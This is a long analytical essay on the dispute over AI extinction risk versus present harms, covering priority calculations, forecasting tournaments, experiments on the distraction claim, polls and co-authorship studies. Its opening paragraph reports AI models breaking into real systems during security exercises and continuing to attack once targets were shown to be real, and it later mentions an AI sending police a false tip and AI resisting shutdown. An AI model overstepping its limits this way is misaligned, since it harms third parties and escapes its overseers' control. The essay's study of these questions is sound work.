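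The report doesn't show that Claude wanted to survive or gain power either. In September, Anthropic had looked for more worrying motives behind earlier incidents where its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. But the model still attacked when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. Anthropic was judging its own product, so outsiders should want to repeat the analysis. Someone with the present-harms framing could also blame the company, as Philip Ball did after OpenAI's hacking incident.

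### A small chance against a certain harm

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the probability of extinction. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, which cost the same, and ranks them by this formula:

priority = probability of the harm × severity × share of the risk that the project removes.

One project is research on controlling superintelligence. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, and the research would remove a thousandth of the risk. The other project would correct biased and faulty decision systems. The harm from these systems is certain, so its probability is 1. If that harm is as bad as 10,000 deaths and the project would prevent half of it, the project scores 1 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 5,000.

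| Invented probability of extinction | Score for control research | Score for correcting present systems | Higher priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 5,000 | Control research |
| 1% | 80,000 | 5,000 | Control research |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 5,000 | Control research |
| 0.01% | 800 | 5,000 | Present systems |
| 0.001% | 80 | 5,000 | Present systems |

The ranking flips at a probability of about 0.06 percent. It depends equally on the share of the risk that the research removes. If the research removed only a millionth of the risk, it would score 800 even at a probability of 10 percent, and correcting present systems would rank first. The computer scientist Andrew Ng expressed a similar doubt when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody could yet work on productively. A longtermist could put control research back in first place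 by counting future generations. If 8 trillion lives were at stake and the research removed the original share of the risk, it would score 80,000 even at a probability of 0.001 percent.

Most expert estimates of the probability are well above 0.06 percent. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction, and between 38 and 51 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, depending on the wording of the question. For one version, which covered extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, which suggests that a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50 percent on a similar question, which shows how much the answer depends on who is asked.

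Grace and colleagues' survey is still the usual point of comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used it as the human baseline for 241 language models' answers to the same question. The models learned from human writing, so their agreement with the survey would not be independent support for its findings.

The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 2 percent chance if AI progressed slowly, and 10 percent if it progressed rapidly, that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Such an event would worry people on either side.

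AI researchers did not automatically treat extinction as the priority, even when they gave it a high probability. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 54 percent considered Russell's worry that a machine might give people exactly what they asked for and not what they wanted to be a very important problem or among the most important in the field. Yet respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They also worried about nearer harms. 86 percent thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent thought the same of economic inequality. Some 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and that result was the same when bias was added to the examples of such research.

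The calculation cannot persuade someone who rejects the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject 0.001 percent as firmly as 10 percent. Unlike car accidents or asteroid strikes, extinction by AI has neither past cases nor an accepted theory from which to calculate the odds. Forecasters can only use judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". Without a probability, the control research could score 80 or 800,000, so the formula gives no ranking. Entering zero would misrepresent their view, because they don't claim to know that extinction is impossible.

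Other people would object to the multiplication. If the bank wrongly refused a family a mortgage, many would say it owes them compensation, and that a bigger expected benefit elsewhere doesn't remove that obligation. Someone who believes in helping the worst-off first could likewise put reducing algorithmic injustice ahead of preventing extinction, whichever probability in the table is right. Progress in AI has no bearing on this part of the dispute.

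### Huw Price's "big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks that even a rough, low estimate of the risk is enough to require a serious look. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) starts from a rule of risk management that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors follow this rule when they treat many patients as possible heart attack cases, though most turn out not to be. They accept the time and money spent on false alarms because a patient whose heart attack is missed may die.

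Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of disaster per launch, but its engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100. Price argues that the acceptable risk should be far lower when humanity is at stake. He suggests a very crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation.

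The two sides therefore carry different burdens of proof. People who want the risk of extinction investigated need to show only that it isn't negligible, so anyone who wants to set it aside must be almost certain that it is. In 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price replied that the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to be so sure when leading scientists disagreed.

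Price anticipated two objections. The first is that nobody can calculate the odds. He replied that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who must decide have to use whatever rough estimates they can get. The second is that the rule would forbid almost anything, because anyone could invent a terrible enough disaster. He answered that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

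That last reply is open to challenge because it depends on numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor consider baseless. Their best answer to Price, though, is that a government needs reasons the public can examine before it restricts who may release AI models, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't qualify. Such restrictions impose a much greater burden than investigating a danger does, and the burden falls on some people much more than others. The *Challenger* engineers could point to data about seals they had designed, and they were asking only for a delay. Price's rule also applies to the remedy, so people should assess the risk that restrictions will concentrate power, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, even if it seems unlikely.

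Price is right that people should not dismiss the risk of extinction without investigating it, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this doesn't justify every costly precaution. Price's argument is not a reason to neglect present harms either, and he wanted researchers and regulators to deal with both.

### What counts as evidence

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The specialists were more worried about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. This suggests that the two sides don't disagree merely because they lack information, which a long and careful discussion could have supplied.

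The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read, argued online and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) also discusses the experiment.

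Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems able to act autonomously in dangerous ways, such as resisting shutdown. On average, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

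Some of the disagreement was about timing. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics put the chance that AI would cause one at 30 percent and the worried group put it at 40 percent. They also disagreed about how readily AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences reflected different ideas of what makes a good argument. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and on the precedent of humans wiping out less intelligent species.

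The experiment's 22 participants can't represent everyone who argues about AI. Open Philanthropy staff, who worked for the project's funder, and the effective altruism community recommended the worried participants, and the organisers didn't recruit the sceptics to speak for AI ethics. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the disagreement over extinction than about the disagreement over what to do first. Several sceptics considered even a 1 percent risk high, so a large difference in probability estimates need not lead to an equally large difference over policy.

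Forecasters' records offer little help in deciding which group to trust about extinction. The superforecasters had been worse than the specialists at predicting AI progress, but across all the tournament's settled questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why records are of little use for very rare events. They imagine one perfect forecaster and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure of telling them apart. Someone who rated a one-in-a-million danger at 1 percent could therefore have an excellent record.

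Another difficulty is that a single probability mixes evidence with ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, so you know only that between one and four sides have a star. You might still put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, by assuming that the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen.

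Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement into evidence for catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance, with the three adding up to 1. The probability of catastrophe is then C / (C + N). A sceptic who assigns 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe, 0.4995 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance gets a probability of 0.1 percent. A worried expert could assign the same 0.0005 to evidence for catastrophe but only 0.0015 to evidence against it, leaving 0.998 for ignorance, and get 25 percent. Although they agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, their estimates differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about the strength of the evidence against it.

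Nobody asked the participants for these figures, and Lohn suspects that the real groups also disagreed about the case for catastrophe. But the distinction would help in the wider dispute, where one person complains that there is no evidence of extinction and another that there is no evidence of safety. Both complaints could be true, and asking both people what evidence there is for each outcome would be more useful than asking them for a number.

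The 2026 incidents come close to meeting both sides' standards of evidence. They show what deployed or tested systems did on real computers, which is the kind of evidence that researchers who study present harms ask for. They are also mild examples of behaviour that safety researchers had predicted from theory. How far they support a forecast about superintelligence is still a matter of judgement, because a system that sends the police a false tip is very different from one that nobody can switch off.

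## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that fear of extinction feeds a race between countries to develop AI, which brings technology companies more investment and weakens calls to regulate them. They also complained that this fear lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They dismissed warnings about existential risk as "fearmongering narratives". Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines* that people can worry about two things at once.

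The distraction claim holds that warnings about extinction have caused present harms to get less attention, money or political will than they otherwise would have. Whether concern about bias has risen or fallen since 2023 doesn't settle this. Concern might have risen further without the warnings, or fallen because of something else in the news.

Critics also differ about what the warnings divert. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) focuses on public concern, because misinformation and lost privacy "look inconsequential when stacked up against human annihilation". Others focus on media coverage. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists accuse industry leaders of monopolising the global discussion, with help from reporters who invite their predictions. Joy Buolamwini feared that the warnings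 would divert money as well as legislators' attention. Bender and Hanna wrote in Scientific American that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Any of these claims could be true even if the others are false, so each needs its own test.

| What the warnings might divert | What would test it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | Whether people who hear about extinction worry less about present harms than similar people who don't |
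| Media space | Whether outlets run fewer stories on present harms when they run more on extinction |
| Money | Whether funders give less to groups working on present harms than they otherwise would |
| Lawmakers' time | Whether bills, hearings and summits leave out present harms to make room for extinction |

### What the argument has to assume

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first premises are that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies turn discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Another is that these effects distract from harms today. For each effect, the researchers asked whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction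 causes it, and whether it reduces attention to present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the fear of extinction. Executives are also prominent in AI policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives were just as prominent in debates about their industries, and they usually played risks down.

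Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies talk mainly about the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, Google's chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline. Politicians also addressed present harms. That year, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

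The researchers concluded that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, although they accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer who spends a month removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so he has an interest in the answer. Their examples stop in 2024 and show only that companies and politicians sometimes deal with present harms, which few critics would deny.

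Talk of extinction can crowd out other subjects only where they compete for something in fixed supply, such as space on a newspaper's front page or time at a summit. Richards and colleagues thought that attention is limited in the same way, and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. It is less clear that worry is limited in this way, because someone frightened by one danger of AI may become more suspicious of the others.

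### Three experiments on public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk makes people worry less about AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which had 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

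Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated possible outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI was capable of causing them, how likely they were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

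In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about equally on a scale from 1 to 10. The similar ratings are odd if the catastrophes they had in mind included the end of humanity, and suggest that some people did not answer carefully.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The next table shows how they changed ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. If the distraction claim were right about public concern, these changes should be negative.

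| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Second | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Second | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Third | AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Third | AI's capability to cause them | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
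| Third | Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Third | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives adjusted p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass that test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for the number of tests.

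Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only one that remains clearly significant after the adjustment. The one decrease is some evidence against the claim in the paper's title. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a little under 5 percent of the scale's range. The result looked strong before the adjustment. Afterwards its p-value was 0.051, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, which doesn't prove that there was no effect.

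The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, and this is the better reason to doubt it. It was most likely due to chance. But the third experiment did not exactly repeat the second. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each participant rated only one statement about present harms, whereas everyone in the third rated all the statements. Reading the full list may have reminded people of harms that the headlines had distracted them from.

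The participants also didn't have to make the kind of choice that worries critics. They could give a 9 to both bias and extinction, whereas an editor with one slot has to choose. They read a few headlines once and answered soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show what years of coverage do. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction immediately makes ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but they don't test whether it affects how foundations divide their budgets or how legislators fill their agendas.

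### Policies, searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues drew on a late 2023 analysis that looked for the effect outside the laboratory, using five kinds of evidence: policies, internet searches, social media followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author, who works in AI governance and feels closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp, called none of the five conclusive on its own.

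The main policy example was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which dealt with bias, fraud, deception, privacy and job losses even though it came after months of publicity about extinction. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". That year, members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. But introducing a bill takes little effort, and we can't tell from the executive order what officials would have written if the Statement on AI Risk had never appeared.

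Google searches for Bender, Gebru, Whittaker and several AI ethics organisations were generally about as common after the spring of 2023 as before, or more common. The author tried to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI as a whole, and most of the estimates were close to zero. For each standard deviation of extra interest in extinction, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, rose by the same amount. These estimates assume that nothing else, such as a news story about both subjects, moved the two kinds of search together, which is hard to believe because the two camps were arguing in public that year.

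Prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of publicity. The dispute itself could explain this, because journalists who report a warning about extinction usually want somebody to contradict it. If so, the larger audience for Bender and Whittaker did not necessarily bring more attention to content moderators or people wrongly refused loans. Searches and follower counts are also poor measures of media coverage, because they reflect what interested the public rather than what editors published.

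Grant records show that the Ford Foundation, a large American philanthropy, increased its support for two groups that work on present harms. In 2021 it granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on present harms, but they gave no deadline.

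These figures make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these applications may have been under review before the publicity began. A few successful applicants can't represent a whole field, and the sums need to be compared with what donors gave to AI safety over the same period. If funding for both areas grew but safety funding grew much faster, critics could still say that money had gone to the wrong place.

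The comparison with environmentalism did not settle the question, as the author more or less admitted. Air pollution contributes to roughly a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet few people complain that concern about climate change distracts from it. This may be because concern about one does not reduce concern about the other. It may also be because hardly anyone cares about today's environmental damage but dismisses forecasts of worse, whereas that combination is common in the dispute over AI.

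The author came to think that whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms mattered less than the size of the risks. This view has some merit, since whether any money should go towards preventing extinction depends on whether extinction is a serious possibility. But the question of diverted attention still matters to anyone who wants the two sides to cooperate, because people have a reason to avoid partners whose success they believe reduces their own funding.

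### The Bletchley summit

The distraction claim is strongest for events with a fixed timetable, where subjects compete for time. The British government held such an event, a summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality.

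Two days before the AI summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners protested in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They included British and American trade union federations, Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, reported their complaint that the event focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". The signatories wanted it to address the harm to people who lose their jobs because of an algorithm or are marked down by a lender because of their postcode.

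The organisers had explained beforehand that they did not want to play down bias or misinformation, but thought national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle them. Swoboda and colleagues find this reasonable and compare it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave local air pollution to others. The comparison works better for harm done by a bank that lends in one country than for harm done by companies whose products make the same errors everywhere.

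At the summit, talk of extinction clearly took up time that could have gone to present harms. It is harder to say whether present harms would have had more time without it, because the summit might not have happened without that spring's alarm about extinction. That alarm may be why ministers met at all, and they spent a quarter of their discussion of risk on rights and fairness.

Much of the letter was about who took part in the summit rather than its agenda. Cantwell-Corn and the unions objected that companies had seats while the workers and communities most affected by AI did not. The same objection would apply to a summit on algorithmic bias with the same guest list. The signatories argued that dealing with present harms would "lay the foundations for managing future risks", and they did not ask the government to ignore those risks.

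### Which warnings move people to act

Some people who fear extinction now think it is the wrong thing to talk about in public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of warnings have failed to produce a mass movement for regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and believe the existential risk is real. They want people to demand rules because of harms that affect their daily lives, and hope the same rules will also help prevent a catastrophe.

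They offer three psychological reasons for the failure. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The researchers took these reasons from work on other subjects and admit they have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

Their main evidence is a test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This method stops people from calling everything important.

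Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and near the bottom in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Inequality also did badly. Mental health did too, mainly because of a single message about a chatbot acting as a therapist.

The result supports the present-harms framing less than the paper's title suggests. Bias and exploitation are closer to the theme of inequality than to the two themes that ranked highest, and much of the fear about jobs concerns losses that haven't happened yet. In focus groups, people who cared about jobs rarely saw the issue as political and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The method also guarantees that some theme comes last, so extinction may still persuade some people even though it is less persuasive than jobs. People who choose a message in a survey also may not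 go on to sign a petition or call a senator.

Online search data fit the same pattern. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Statement on AI Risk came out but stayed very low, and searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025. Both then rose along with searches about suicides linked to chatbots, after the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Trippenbach and colleagues treat this as evidence that a concrete harm can create demand for regulation. It also weakly suggests that the two kinds of concern can rise together, though search data can't show whether one caused the other.

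A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports that meetings about proposed data centres in American towns have drawn so many people that organisers moved them outdoors, while the largest AI safety protest in the world drew fewer. People who might live beside a data centre have an obvious reason to turn up, so almost any distant cause would draw a smaller crowd. The post also puts the share of people worried about losing control of AI at 36 percent, down from 67 percent two years earlier, and attributes the figures to the Seismic Foundation. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, describe such concern as steady at around 60 percent. Neither trend deserves much weight until somebody reconciles these figures.

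Warnings about extinction can change what people believe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a talk and discussion at the Harvard event mentioned earlier raised the audience's median estimate of the risk from 50 to 70 percent. Afterwards, 96 percent of respondents thought the risk should be a global priority, and people who had known least about the subject shifted most. But the audience had chosen to attend, and nobody measured whether they later acted on their views.

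If most people find extinction easy to ignore, talk of it can't have drawn much of their concern away from bias or jobs. But it could still hurt both camps, because a campaigner who spends five minutes on television talking about extinction may win less support for regulation of any kind than one who talks about children.

### Public opinion in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, after Coxon's resignation and the OpenAI hacking incident, Americans had heard a great deal about both sorts of danger. The pollster AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

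In the AP-NORC poll, protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control were each called a high priority for the government by about eight in ten respondents, so at least six in ten must have chosen both. We would expect less overlap if the two concerns competed for people's attention, although AP-NORC did not make anybody choose between them. According to Labow, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well.

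Longer trends are harder to interpret. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. The spread of ChatGPT and the warnings about extinction both came between those two surveys, so it's impossible to tell from the figures what effect each had. The share was still 52 percent in June 2026, after three more years of warnings.

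YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups could read the same headlines, so their politics or the sources they trust must affect how they respond.

In June 2026 only 9 percent of Americans told Pew Research Center that they were more excited than concerned about AI. But most people don't want to abandon the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a public that wants to slow development, not stop it, and that expects scientific advances while worrying about jobs.

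In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI might threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Independent safety standards for AI companies had the support of 86 percent, 13 points more than the share concerned about survival, so at least 13 percent of respondents wanted the standards for some other reason.

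## How much safety and ethics researchers work together

Poll respondents can support both human control of AI and protection for workers without joining a camp, but researchers have to choose co-authors, conferences and funders, and their publications record some of those choices. In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller used these records to study who writes papers with whom. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how safety and ethics researchers write about each other's fields. Both studies found little contact between the two fields, but it is less clear that the dispute over extinction and present harms keeps them apart.

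### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve venues, published from 2020 to 2025. Nine of the venues cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in AI ethics, fairness, or secure and trustworthy systems. They drew up 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 papers, the keywords matched 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers, but they also matched many irrelevant ones. The researchers therefore used a language model to screen the title and abstract of every matching paper and remove papers mainly about other topics, which left 6,442.

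Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. The 2,874 papers with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, the 2,959 with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the 609 with both as mixed. They then scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed.

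In the resulting network, two people have a tie if they have written a paper together. Homophily, the share of ties that join people from the same field, was 83.1 percent. A network of six people can show about the same homophily. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen work on safety and have all written with one another, which makes three ties. Dee, Eli and Fay work on ethics, and Eli has written with both Dee and Fay, which makes two more. If Chen and Dee have also written a paper together, five of the six ties stay within a field, so homophily is 83 percent.

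The small network also shows what Roytburg and Miller meant by paths and bridges. The shortest path from Ana to Fay runs through Chen, Dee and Eli and takes four steps. Every path between the fields goes through both Chen and Dee, so if either of them left, the fields would lose contact. Of the nine pairs with one person from each field, four (44 percent) are within two steps of each other.

To judge whether 44 percent is low, we can keep the ties and repeatedly reassign the field labels at random. Ten of the network's 15 pairs are within two steps of each other, so with random labels, on average 67 percent of cross-field pairs would be within two steps. The fields in this example are therefore further apart than we would expect by chance. Roytburg and Miller ran the same test on the real network, shuffling the labels a thousand times.

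| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author linked within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The top 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, carry 58.0 percent of the paths between safety and ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. But the same people would carry 52.9 percent of the paths between two random groups, so most of the concentration comes from a few authors having a great many coauthors, and the boundary between safety and ethics adds only about five points. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the paths through the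 top 1 percent disappeared. They present this as evidence of fragility, but the removal had the same effect when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled.

The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap between the fields, but the gap is modest, and it looks less like a split between two camps when compared with the links inside each field. Within five steps, 23.6 percent of safety pairs were linked but only 15.0 percent of ethics pairs. The ethics figure is lower than the cross-field one, so an ethics researcher was more likely to be within five steps of a random safety researcher than of a random ethics researcher. At seven steps, the difference between cross-field pairs and the average for pairs within a field was no longer statistically significant. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered in small groups, which would leave them far from most other researchers whatever they thought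 about extinction.

### Would any two specialisms look like this?

The 83.1 percent figure needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Roytburg and Miller report that it is significantly above chance but don't give the chance value. Random pairing would produce a figure of about half, since the two sides are of similar size.

Even that comparison exaggerates the preference for one's own side, because the labels come from the same papers as the ties. When two people write a safety paper together, it creates a tie between them and moves both their scores towards safety. So some homophily would appear even if nobody cared which field a co-author came from. Shuffling the labels removes this effect from the baseline but leaves it in the observed figure.

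It is also unclear how authors are assigned to a side. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaboration between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But by their definition, an author from one group could never have written a paper with an author from the other, because the paper would have to be purely about safety and purely about ethics at once. Yet about 17 percent of the ties cross between the fields. The network figures must use a looser label, probably one that places mixed authors on whichever side they lean towards. If so, many of the people counted on each side have used the vocabulary of both fields.

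The main thing missing from Roytburg and Miller's study is a comparison with another pair of specialisms. Researchers in machine translation and robot control, for example, presumably write mostly within their own groups, and nobody would call that a schism. If those two groups had a homophily of 80 percent, the figure for safety and ethics would be unremarkable, but if they had 60 percent, the safety and ethics figure would need an explanation beyond ordinary specialisation. The study also pooled all six years, so its figures can't show whether collaboration fell after the public quarrel of 2023.

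They suggest that the separation comes from two arguments, the distraction claim and engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. They tested neither argument and conclude that the barriers seem "more social and institutional than they are intellectual".

### How authors treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched 3,555 papers for contact between safety and ethics researchers that co-authorship records miss. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers published since 2018 at FAccT and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled 1,780 papers from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including some that had not been peer-reviewed.

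Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that never mentions the other field gets 1 for engagement, and one that is mainly about the relationship between the fields gets 4. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high, and 1 and 2 as low, gives four combinations of engagement and integration, which they call modes of engagement. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text they could not obtain.

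| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to engage. Someone who writes about cleaning up mislabelled training data, for example, may have no reason to discuss extinction or content moderators' pay. Some papers also mention the other field too little to meet the threshold for engagement. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40 percent of the safety papers refer to the other field at least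 once, mostly in passing.

"Radical confrontation" is also a harsh name for what the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it for attempts to discredit the other side, but one of their examples is Raji and colleagues' argument about products that don't work, which is a reasoned criticism whether or not it was right. The count of 32 therefore probably overstates the number of hostile papers in the collection.

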